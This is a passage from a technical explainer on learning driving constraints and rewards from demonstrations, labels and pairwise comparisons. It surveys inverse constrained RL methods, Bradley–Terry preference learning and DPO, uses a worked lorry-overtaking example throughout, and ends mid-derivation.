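The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Once we fix λ, the term λε is constant, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a weight of −λ on the cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the two problems have no "duality gap", meaning that at the right λ, the Lagrangian's highest value equals the best reward available within the limit.

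In the example, the critical penalty is 0.83 per second, because D then scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, the same as A. At any higher penalty the car stays in its lane, so a lane weight of −1 or −50 has the same effect as a ban. The softer limit of 0.3 seconds corresponds to this critical penalty. But the two drives score the same there, so we still need the limit to fix how often the car may use the shoulder.

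### Why the price changes with the traffic

The penalty needed to keep the car in its lane depends on how much the car can gain by breaking the rule. Suppose the lorry breaks down and roadworks have closed the other lane. Over the next minute, a car that spends three seconds on the shoulder covers 1,500 metres, and a car that waits covers none. The penalty now has to be at least 5 per second. The judge's lane weight of −2 was more than enough behind a moving lorry, but here the car goes round, because that scores 15 − 6 = 9 and waiting scores 0. With a limit of zero on time outside the lane, the car stays behind the lorry in both cases.

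A fixed penalty therefore lets the amount of rule-breaking vary with the traffic, whereas the implied penalty varies if the amount of rule-breaking is limited instead. Neither approach is right everywhere. Many careful drivers would use the shoulder to creep round a broken-down lorry, but a car absolutely banned from the shoulder would wait behind the lorry until a recovery truck arrived.

### Telling a steep price from a ban

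The good and bad labels on the four drives require the lane weight to be below −1 but set no lower bound, so they fit a penalty of 2, a penalty of 200 and a prohibition equally well. More drives like D would not help distinguish these possibilities, but two other kinds of evidence would.

A choice with a lot at stake helps show whether bad driving is forbidden or only costly. If a trusted driver goes round the broken-down lorry, then 15 + 3*l* ≥ 0, so the lane weight *l* is at least −5, which rules out a ban. If the driver waits, *l* is at most −5, and if the driver also refused a larger gain, that upper bound would be lower still.

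The other is a very small violation. A finite penalty grows with the seconds spent outside the lane, whereas a judge enforcing a ban objects to any time outside it. Suppose a car passes the lorry with the progress of D but touches the shoulder for only half a second. The judge accepts B, so the cut-off for a good label is at most 3, and a bad label on this drive implies 6 + 0.5*l* < 3, or *l* below −6. If the judge also rejects a touch of a tenth of a second, *l* is below −30. A good label on the half-second drive would instead show that the penalty is finite and, given what the demonstration of A established about closeness, under 16 per second.

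However many times a judge refuses to accept a violation, those refusals can't prove that the rule is absolute. In practice, a planner only needs a penalty larger than anything it could gain by breaking the rule, but that penalty is hard to set because nobody knows in advance what situations the planner will meet on the road. Asking the judge for the reason behind a label may be quicker than collecting more labels.

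### Constraints from good driving alone

A learner can infer a prohibition without seeing anyone break it if it is given the reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019) argued in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians, are more natural as hard constraints than as penalties. Their method uses the reward to predict what an unconstrained driver would do. If experts repeatedly avoid drives with a higher reward, the method treats this as evidence that those drives are forbidden.

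They start from the maximum entropy model but allow only drives that respect the constraints. For a proposed set of constraints *C*, each demonstrated drive τ has probability

exp(reward(τ)) / Z(*C*),

where Z(*C*) sums exp(reward) over the permitted drives only. The probability is zero if τ breaks a constraint in *C*. The algorithm begins with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

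Suppose we record experts behind the lorry ten times, and they choose A every time. Without constraints, the model gives D a probability of 88% and A only 7%. Forbidding use of the shoulder removes D from the sum and raises A to 61%, which makes the ten recordings nearly two billion times more probable.

But every ban on something the experts did not do shrinks Z(*C*), so adding one never lowers the likelihood. After the ban on the shoulder, a ban on waiting behind the lorry would raise A to 97% and make the recordings another hundred times more probable, even though waiting is legal. These methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data well, and they need a rule for when to stop.

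The known reward also has to be right. If it counted only progress, cutting in would look as attractive as using the shoulder, and the learner would forbid both, even though the judge's weights only penalize closeness. The learner tends to turn preferences the designer leaves out of the reward into prohibitions. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraints could explain the same drives.

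### The alternating algorithm

Scobee and Sastry's search works only for a finite list of states and actions, and it requires a model of how the world responds. Anwar and colleagues removed both restrictions with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The method, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, alternates between the policy and the network:

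1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible while keeping the cost under the current network close to zero. A Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when it doesn't.
2. Let the policy drive, and record what it does.
3. Adjust the network so that it rates the experts' drives as more permitted and the policy's drives as less permitted.
4. Repeat until the policy drives like the experts.

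The update in step 3 has the same form as the maximum entropy gradient, with the logarithm of the network's output in place of the features. An extra term pushes the outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

In the lorry example, the first policy passes on the shoulder, where no expert has driven. The network lowers its rating for the shoulder, so the next policy has to do something else. If it overtakes cleanly, it matches the experts and the process stops.

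Training a new policy in every round is slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse the old policy's drives for several updates of the network. They reweight the drives to correct for the change in policy, and stop when the old and new policies differ too much. They found that the learned constraints also worked for simulated robots with different bodies or rewards.

Two other approaches help when it is unclear why an expert never does something. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) combines several tasks that share a constraint. A driver who never uses the shoulder on one route may have had no reason to, but someone who avoids it on every route is probably obeying a rule. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not require a known reward. If several drivers each keep their average cost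 within a limit, and cost is a weighted sum of features, then any mixture of those drivers also stays within it. A policy whose feature expectation is a weighted average of those of safe drivers is therefore safe, whatever the drivers wanted. From A and B alone, this would permit up to one second of closeness and no time on the shoulder, because nothing beyond that range has been shown to be safe.

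### What bad examples add

A learner shown only good drives has to guess which other drives are forbidden. Peng and Billard (2024) make this guess more carefully in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. They treat the demonstrations as permitted and the learner's own attempts as unlabelled, because an attempt may be acceptable. Their method picks out the attempts far from every demonstration as reliably forbidden, then trains a classifier on these and the demonstrations. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) instead treats attempts that earn a high reward as forbidden, since the experts presumably had a reason not to make them.

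Neither method uses examples that a person has labelled bad. Distance works well for the shoulder, but it can also mark a skilful swerve around debris as bad, as can an autoencoder's estimate of familiarity. Labelling D "bad" and the swerve "good" would resolve both cases.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn the cost from labels of safe and unsafe behavior. Their example is driving, where it is easy to define a reward for travel time but hard to define a cost for every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. An evaluator, either a person or a program, watches a whole drive and then marks each segment as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment.

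Strictly, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for all its moments. In a long segment that product collapses towards zero and makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every moment the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate for a given state and action is

P(safe) = time in safe segments / (time in safe segments + time in unsafe segments),

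and anything below one half counts as unsafe.

Labelling whole drives can make ordinary driving count as unsafe. Suppose each drive behind the lorry lasts 20 seconds, and the evaluator marks A and B safe and C and D unsafe. Ordinary driving in the lane takes up 39 seconds of the safe drives and 33 of the unsafe ones, so its safety estimate is 54% and it counts as safe. With one more drive like C, the estimate falls to 44%, and ordinary driving counts as unsafe. Labelling shorter segments reduces the problem, because most of C then gets a safe label, but it requires more work from the evaluator.

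The learned cost errs on the side of caution. An unsafe moment never appears in a safe segment, so the learned cost can be too high but not too low. Chirra and colleagues proved that a policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost, provided the feedback covers every state. To reduce labelling, they ask the evaluator only about drives with enough states that the evaluator has not yet seen. In standard safety tests and simulated self-driving scenarios, they report performance close to that of a learner given the true cost.

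Safe and unsafe labels don't show how serious a violation is. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) sort drives into good, bad and very bad, and ask a person roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. In one of their tests, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. The order of the groups shows that the second region is worse, but recovering the tenfold difference also requires the gap comparisons.

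### Limits that may be broken

A hard limit is often impossible to keep in traffic. A car can be holding a safe gap and lose it when someone pulls in ahead. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) therefore presents a method for learning constraints that hold on average over many drives. The method finds the best policy under the current cost and adds it to a collection. It then raises the cost of the policies in the collection as far as possible without pushing the experts' average cost over the limit. In theory, this ends with a policy that drives like the expert. The practical version loses that guarantee because it replaces a difficult step with a simpler one.

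The procedure also gives less weight to the policy's drives when they resemble the experts', because it would otherwise raise and lower the cost of the same behaviour at once. In four small simulated tasks, the learned constraint had a squared error of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. On recordings of German motorways, the procedure learned a limit on speed and following distance that gave a high cost to fewer of the demonstrated states than the earlier methods did.

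Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use "soft" in another sense. Their constraint is a penalty that the learner estimates with the maximum entropy method and subtracts from a known reward. Their opening example is whether to break the speed limit in an emergency, but their experiments use small grids in which the reward is −4 for each step, 10 for reaching the goal and −50 for a violation.

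A ban, an average limit and a penalty each have a different effect in the emergency. Suppose ten minutes of speeding gains 2 units of reward on an ordinary trip and 100 on a trip to hospital. Suppose also that the limit is an average of 0.1 minutes of speeding per trip, and the penalty is 1 unit per minute.

| Emergencies | Ban | Average limit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip in 100 | Never speeds | Speeds in every emergency | Speeds in every emergency |
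| Every second trip | Never speeds | Speeds in one emergency in 50 | Speeds in every emergency |
| None | Never speeds | Speeds on one ordinary trip in 100 | Never speeds |

A limit on the average number of violations gives sensible behaviour only while emergencies are as common as they were when someone set the limit. A fixed penalty for each violation works better for speeding, because whether speeding is justified depends on its benefit on that particular trip. Limiting the average makes more sense for violations like losing following distance, which other drivers often cause and which don't benefit anyone much.

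Learning any of these from recordings is harder. Suppose the data contains 100 trips, the driver sped to hospital on one of them, and the known reward does not account for emergencies. Scobee and Sastry's formula gives zero probability to any drive that breaks a constraint, so the hospital trip prevents the learner from inferring a speed limit. Fitting a penalty for speeding by maximum entropy gives about 0.66 per minute. The model then speeds on one trip in 100, as the driver did, but on random trips, whether or not anyone is ill.

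### Tests on motorway recordings

In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) learned constraints from human drivers for use in an ordinary planner. They wanted to learn only where the car must not go, and to keep the planner's objective, which had terms for smoothness, speed and lane position, simple enough for engineers to adjust by hand. The data came from cameras above a stretch of the US 101 motorway.

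They first trained an autoencoder on the human drives, so that a large reconstruction error would reveal driving unlike a person's. The planner then generated 91 candidate trajectories for each recorded situation, combining 7 sideways positions with 13 speeds up to 24 metres per second. It discarded those that the current constraint forbade and chose the best of the rest. If that choice looked unlike human driving, the method marked it as forbidden. It marked everything the human did as permitted, updated the constraint network and repeated the process.

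With the final constraint, 0.5% of the planned trajectories led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In about 1.6% of cases, the planner found no permitted trajectory. This last failure is specific to constraints, because a planner that uses penalties can always choose the least bad trajectory. It may happen when the planner most needs to act. Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute the failures to constraints that were too restrictive.

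The collision figure is hard to judge. Rezaee and Yadmellat report no result for the same planner without the learned constraint, so we can't tell how many collisions the constraint prevented. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react, and the test covered single plans, not continuous driving.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested methods on known rules, because nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers observe. They trained artificial experts either to drive at no more than 40 metres per second or to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The experts drove in 3,041 scenes from the German recordings. Each method then had to infer the rule from their drives and train a policy that obeyed it. The table gives the share of 100 test runs that broke the rule, and the average reward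 the policy collected before breaking any rule.

| Method | Speed rule broken | Reward | Distance rule broken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty inside the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Anwar and colleagues' method | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Range of possible constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The method in the first row broke the rules least often but drove very badly. The method in the last row, which was proposed with the benchmark, learns a probability distribution over constraints and requires the policy to satisfy every constraint it samples, which makes the policy more cautious. Even so, it broke a rule consisting of a single number in a quarter to a third of the runs, after learning from experts who had followed that rule. In a separate test on a simulated robot, Liu and colleagues mixed violations into the demonstrations,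 and the learned policies broke the constraint more often as the share of violations grew.

The rules are crude. A gap of 20 metres is dangerously short at 40 metres per second, because a car covers it in half a second, but it is more than drivers usually leave in a slow queue. The survey by Liu and colleagues uses the safe gap when merging as its example of a constraint that depends on traffic, speed and weather.

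*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents a method for learning constraints that an engineer can read. The method draws boxes around the feature values found in human drives and forbids everything outside them. It then drops any rule that a learning agent rarely breaks, on the assumption that an agent seeking reward would break any rule that mattered. From the German recordings, it learned a top speed of about 47 metres per second, a minimum gap of about 19 metres, and minimum distances from both edges of the road. In simulation, agents under these rules collided and left the road less often than agents with a hand-written reward.

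Because the rules are readable, people can also spot the bad ones. One forbids speeds below 20.7 metres per second (about 74 kilometres per hour), so a car that obeyed it could not stop for a traffic jam. Another pushes the car one lane to the left in some situations, though Baert and colleagues themselves doubt this is desirable. Both rules describe what drivers on those stretches of motorway happened to do.

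Baert and colleagues tested whether learned constraints carry over to a new task, a hoped-for advantage over penalties. Simulated robots had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding the same kind of hazard. When constraints learned from reaching were applied to pushing, the true cost roughly doubled, from 26 to 55. When constraints learned from pushing were applied to reaching, the cost fell from 28 to 4.5, but the reward also fell, from 13.9 to 0.5. A true prohibition may hold across tasks, but learned constraints also reflect behavior specific to the task they came from.

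### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries to relax the assumptions behind these results. *DRIVE* (2025) learns readable soft constraints from expert driving and uses them in a planner that also optimises for efficiency and comfort. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, combine the expected reward of each action with an estimate of how safe the states are. Their policy balances caution against higher-reward drives that may include unsafe steps.

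OSIL, a method from Burnwal and colleagues, learns from a few trajectories that achieved a lot but broke the rules badly, and from a large collection that also achieved a lot but varied in safety. It doesn't need a known reward or a set of drives that are all safe. Burnwal and colleagues suggest recordings of cars running red lights as a possible source of the bad trajectories. OSIL learns a cost function that assigns a higher total cost to the bad trajectories than to those in the mixed collection. It trains a policy to imitate the mixed collection while penalizing expected cost, and it increases the weight of the penalty when the policy becomes riskier than the data.

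In six simulated tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Three of the tasks set speed limits for walking or swimming robots, and three had hazards to steer around. In one of the steering tasks, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad trajectories from 50 to 5. OSIL's performance fell gradually, because fewer examples covered fewer kinds of violation, but OSIL outperformed the other methods throughout. None of the tasks involved traffic. The method also needs the mixed collection to show mostly competent behavior, since it has no other information about what the task is.

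*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), by contrast, uses no unsafe data, not even the learner's own attempts in a simulator. The method relies on the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. At that solution, any small change that would raise the reward must break a constraint. The method learns a model of how the system responds to actions from the demonstrations, then uses it to generate slightly different behaviour with a higher reward. It treats this behaviour as forbidden, because the expert could have done it and did not.

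In simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues learned safer constraints from less data than existing methods that work from recordings. The approach suits driving in one respect, because it needs no real or staged crashes. But it treats any reward the expert passes up as evidence of a constraint. If a driver follows a lorry at 40 metres when 30 would be safe and bring more reward, the method infers that something forbids 30 metres, even if the driver keeps the longer gap only out of habit.

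## Comparisons between drives, and how they relate to labels and demonstrations

When an expert passes up a drive that would have earned more reward, the demonstration doesn't show whether a rule forbade that drive or the expert never considered it. A *comparison* is less ambiguous because a judge watches two drives through the same situation and picks the better one, so the rejected drive is known. Researchers call learning a reward from such choices *preference learning*.

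### The Bradley–Terry model

Most preference learning relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two drives have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the judge picks the first with probability

P(first beats second) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

This is the maximum entropy model with only two drives to choose from. At the weights (1, −1.5, −2), drive A earns 3.5, B earns 3, and C and D earn 0. The judge therefore picks A over B with probability 0.62, B over C with probability 0.95, and C over D with probability 0.5.

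Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and that difference is a weighted sum of the differences in features. Suppose a judge answers three questions many times over, picking A over B 62% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and C and D equally often. Write *p*, *c* and *l* for the weights on progress, closeness and leaving the lane. Taking the logarithm of the odds in each case gives

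- for A against B, 2*p* + *c* = 0.5;
- for B against C, −3*p* − 4*c* = 3;
- for C against D, 4*c* − 3*l* = 0.

The solution is (1, −1.5, −2). Three comparisons recover all the weights, including the one on progress, without anyone giving a score.

The calculation works because the judge is inconsistent. How often the judge picks B over A shows how nearly equal the two drives are. A perfectly consistent judge would always pick A over B and B over C, and the learner would get only inequalities, as it did from labels. If lapses of attention led the judge to answer one question in ten at random, the estimated closeness penalty, relative to progress, would fall only from 1.5 to 1.45.

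### Choosing which drives to compare

Each comparison distinguishes between two possibilities at most, so a learner that chooses unhelpful pairs will need many of them. In the lorry example, the demonstration and labels left the closeness weight *c* somewhere between −2 and −3/4. Asking the judge to compare A with C would add no information, because every weight in that range puts A first. A better comparison is between waiting behind the lorry, which earns 3, and overtaking with one and a half seconds too close, which earns 5 + 1.5*c*. The two earn the same at *c* = −1.33, so either answer removes about half the range.

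Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, automated this search for driving. One motivation was that people can show a car how they drive, but that may differ from how they want the car to drive. The learner invented each question from scratch, choosing the starting positions, the movements of the other car and the two drives that the judge would compare. It could therefore ask about situations that rarely occur on the road, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, sets out the procedure in full:

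1. Start by treating all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely.
2. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the current distribution.
3. Search for the question that is expected to rule out the most weights even if the judge gives the less informative of the two answers.
4. Ask it, and reduce the probability of every weight vector that disagrees with the answer. The stronger the disagreement, the larger the reduction.
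5. Return to step 2.

Sadigh proved that this greedy method, which plans only one question ahead, can rule out 95% as much as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions. The proof does not account for errors in the sampling and the search, but the search in step 3 can miss the best question.

In simulated driving, the method approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them from scratch. Sadigh and colleagues then tried it with real people, and the fitted rewards were similar across participants. The participants may have wanted much the same thing from a car, or the features may have been too crude to express their differences. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) returned to the same driving problem in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* and added a feature that a neural network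 learned from the answers. The new model predicted people's choices better than the hand-written features alone and gave each user a distinct reward, which suggests the original features had hidden some real differences.

Comparisons can also test a reward that a learner already has. In one part of the thesis, an automated car plans around a human driver whose reward it has learned. Sadigh used 100 comparisons to estimate how far that reward might be from the person's true one, and arrived at a bound of 0.1. The learned reward was accurate enough for a simulated lane change, where the automated car's plan remained safe for errors up to 0.11. It was too inaccurate for an intersection, where an error of 0.025 was enough to make the plan unsafe.

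The most informative questions tend to be the hardest to answer. With a true closeness weight of −1.5, the judge in the lorry example would prefer waiting to the one-and-a-half-second overtake only 56% of the time. Sadigh's criterion, combined with the Bradley–Terry formula, gives the highest score to a question that compares a drive with itself, because both answers are equally likely whatever the weights are. The simplified update that Sadigh used in practice avoids this. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) takes up the general problem that a learner which chooses questions only to reduce its own uncertainty may ask people things they can't answer.

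### What a crowd found reasonable

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collected human comparisons on a much larger scale at Motional. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Sixty-five annotators, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, saw pairs of drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

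The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to pool these answers into one score per drive, and counted the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the correct choice. They then tested how well various models could predict that choice from how badly each drive violated 14 hand-written rules, such as those against colliding, speeding or passing too close to a pedestrian. One model was a logistic regression on the differences between the two drives' violations. Without a constant term, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of violations as the reward.

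| Model | All pairs | Pairs that split the annotators most evenly | Pairs with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for ties | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Single decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The median annotator agreed with the pooled answers 84.1% of the time, and the weighted sum's agreement rate came within five percentage points of that. On the most evenly split pairs, the weighted sum predicted the majority answer 54.3% of the time, which isn't much of a failure because those pairs hardly had a majority.

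The *rulebook* in the table is close to a ranked list of prohibitions, which experts wrote without seeing the data. It ranks a drive as worse if it broke the more important rule. The severity of a violation matters only when the most important rule broken is the same for both drives. Two of the pairs show where each approach goes wrong. In one, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that drive as better, but the weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. In the other pair, the car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred straying slightly, but the rulebook ranked the other drive as better because it puts driving on the correct side above side clearance. The annotators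 seem to have treated some faults almost as prohibitions and others as drawbacks that could be traded off.

The data is limited because other road users could not react to the car, and the video did not always make clear whether a collision had happened. The rules also left out some things people cared about, such as giving way at a crossing. Most of the drives were poor. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4% of drives broke none. Annotators comparing two drives with collisions could pick the better one but could not mark both as unacceptable.

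### Four kinds of evidence about the same weights

Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison as the simplest case of what they call a *reward-rational choice*. A person chooses from a set of options, each option corresponds to a drive, and the probability of choosing it is

P(option) = exp(β *r*(option)) / (sum of exp(β *r*) over all the options),

where β again measures how consistent the person is. In a comparison the options are the two drives on the screen. In a demonstration they are all the drives the person could have produced. Nobody has to list those drives, because the person searches through them, but the learner may assume the wrong set. If a driver waits behind a lorry because the overtaking lane is closed, and the learner believes that the lane was open, it will infer that the driver prefers waiting.

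Demonstrations, comparisons, labels and scores can then all serve as evidence about one set of weights. With β set to 1, the probability of each is as follows:

- a *demonstration* is a choice among all the drives, with probability exp(*r*) divided by the sum of exp(*r*) over all of them;
- a *comparison* is a choice between two drives, with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)));
- a *label* is a choice against a cut-off, and "good" has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* − cut-off)));
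- a *score* is a noisy reading of *r*, and follows a bell curve centred on it.

When the drives are fixed and the weights vary, statisticians call each of these a *likelihood*, which measures how well a set of weights accounts for the evidence. As an example, we can compare the judge's weights, (1, −1.5, −2), with the lenient ones from the start of the lorry example, (1, −0.5, −0.6). Under the lenient weights, C earns 4 and D earns 4.2. We assume a cut-off of 2 for the label and a typical error of one point for the score.

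| Evidence | Judge's weights | Lenient weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver demonstrates A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Judge prefers B to C | 0.95 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| Judge labels C bad | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| Judge gives C a score of 0 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | about 3,000 |

All four favour the judge's weights, but by very different margins. The demonstration is weak evidence because A is the best drive under both sets of weights. The score is extremely strong evidence, but only under the assumption that the judge is rarely wrong by as much as four points. If the judge's typical error were three points, the ratio would be 2.4. The strength of the label as evidence also depends on knowing the cut-off.

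If the pieces of evidence are independent once the weights are fixed, the learner can multiply their likelihoods, as Jeon and colleagues propose. They may not be independent when one judge supplies several of them, because someone who misjudged the gap in drive C would make the same mistake in the comparison, the label and the score.

Labels fit the account of Jeon and colleagues less well than comparisons do. Someone who picks B over C is choosing between two drives, whereas someone who marks C as bad is choosing a word. Jeon and colleagues treat that word as standing for the drive the judge expected. The learner can't observe that drive, so in practice it has to estimate a cut-off along with the weights. Scores fit even less well, since a score is closer to a measurement than to a choice.

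Each kind of evidence also has gaps that more data of the same kind won't fill. Labels can't rank A against B, since both are labeled good, or C against D, since both are labeled bad. Comparisons can rank either pair but don't show whether a drive is acceptable. Adding 10 points to the reward of every drive doesn't change the probability of any comparison or demonstration, because those probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so only labels and scores can show how good a drive is in absolute terms.

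A planner needs to know a drive's absolute standing only when every option is bad. If at least one is acceptable, the planner just has to find the best drive available. If the search behind the lorry found only C and D, a planner using a reward learned from comparisons would pick one of them. A reward with a cut-off could show that neither is acceptable, and the car could then search for more options or slow down and ask a person to take over.

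Unlike comparisons, demonstrations can include a manoeuvre that nobody had thought to show the judge. They can therefore give the learner a rough idea of the reward quickly, and comparisons can refine it. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined the two in this order because good demonstrations are hard to get from people operating robots, and comparisons alone are a slow way to learn many weights. Jeon and colleagues later let a learner choose which kind of evidence to ask for next. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were later. They also suggest treating a person's choice of feedback as evidence. If a passenger switches the car off when they could have nudged the steering, they probably thought a small correction would not be enough.

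### When both drives are bad

An interface can let the judge reject both drives, but the learner then has to use that answer. For *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.1 million comparisons for robots that navigate by camera among people and obstacles. They began with recordings of people steering robots by remote control. For each of 187,920 camera images, they drew four possible paths: the recorded one, two copies rotated to either side, and a longer or shorter path towards whichever side an annotator thought safer. Eight annotators compared the paths in pairs, with two annotators on every scene, and could also answer "both bad" or "no preference". The researchers left those answers out of the training data.

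The lorry example shows how informative a "both bad" answer can be. If a judge slightly prefers C to D, that answer has probability 0.50 under the judge's weights and 0.45 under the lenient ones, so it hardly distinguishes them. If the judge rejects both, we can treat the answer as two labels. With the cut-off at 2, its probability is 0.78 under the judge's weights and 0.012 under the lenient ones, a ratio of 65. However, the learner has to estimate the cut-off to use such answers, which it doesn't have to do for comparisons.

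Seneviratne and colleagues used the remaining comparisons in two ways. One was to train the robot's policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons in each scene. The other was to fit a Bradley–Terry reward to all the comparisons and train the policy to increase that reward without straying far from its original behaviour. The fitted reward matched people's choices on 83% of comparisons from recordings not used to fit it.

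Under the first method, leaving out the "both bad" answers means that all four paths tie at zero wins if annotators reject every pair in a scene. The tie-breaking rule then favours the path drawn towards the annotator's preferred side. If the scene stays in the training set, the robot learns to imitate a path that the annotators rejected.

Both methods still did better than training on the recorded paths. Averaged over three navigation models, near-collisions on held-out recordings fell by 50% with the first method and 53% with the second. On a real four-legged robot, the policies trained on the recorded paths reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, compared with 22 for the first method and 25 for the second. Seneviratne and colleagues conclude that keeping all the pairs is better than keeping only the winner. The recordings support this conclusion more than the robot runs do, since the two methods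 differed by only three of the 45 robot runs. The methods also trained the policy differently, so the extra pairs may not account for the whole gain.

### Turning labels and rankings into pairs

People often have labels or rankings when their method needs pairs, but both are easy to convert. A ranking of *n* drives gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and a set of labels gives one pair for every combination of a good drive and a bad one. In the lorry example, the four labels become A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D.

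T-REX (Brown et al., 2019) is an early and influential example. It starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, none of which has to be good. It cuts them into shorter clips, assumes that clips from better demonstrations are better than clips from worse ones, and fits a neural network reward with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. On video games and simulated robots, the result often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Imitation would have roughly matched the demonstrators, but T-REX could exceed them because it learned what made one attempt better than another and extrapolated from that. This extrapolation can be risky on a road. If the higher-ranked drives also happen to be faster, the learned reward may keep rising at speeds that nobody demonstrated.

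Converting labels into comparisons helps because it removes the cut-off between good and bad. A strict judge and a lenient one may label different numbers of drives as good, but each places good drives above bad ones, so a learner can pool their pairs without estimating two cut-offs. The bounds on the weights also remain, because C and D must still score below B in the pairs.

But the learner no longer knows where the line between good and bad falls. A batch of drives that are all bad, or all good, gives no pairs. The number of pairs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. A learner can make 10,000 pairs from 100 good drives and 100 bad ones, but the judge made only 200 judgements, and one wrong label corrupts 100 pairs.

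Pairing drives from different situations can also mislead the learner. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road. A car that waits behind it for a minute earns 0, and a judge who wants the car to stay off the shoulder labels this good. On another day, a car overtakes a moving lorry but spends two seconds too close. It earns 5 − 3 = 2, and the judge labels it bad because waiting would have earned 3. Pairing the two drives teaches the learner to rank a drive that earned 0 above one that earned 2. The judge never compared them and applied a different standard to each. Pairs made from labels are safest when both drives start from the same situation. T-REX clips raise a similar problem within a single drive, since even a poor drive has good moments.

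### Training the policy without a separate reward

CHOP's second method trains twice, once to fit the reward and once to improve the policy, while *direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains only once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023, and driving researchers have since adopted it. DPO starts from a *reference policy* π₀, usually a planner already trained to imitate human driving.

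Suppose that we did have a reward *r* and wanted to improve the planner without letting it drift too far from π₀. For a given scene, we would look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β KL(π, π₀).

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference and is unrelated to the judge's consistency. DPO follows from this in four steps.

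1. Define a new policy by π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(*r*(τ)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.
2. Solving that definition for the reward gives *r*(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Every policy is therefore the best one for some reward, and we can read that reward off its probabilities. This is the *implicit reward*.
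3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both drives start from the same scene and share the same Z, so the unknown term cancels.
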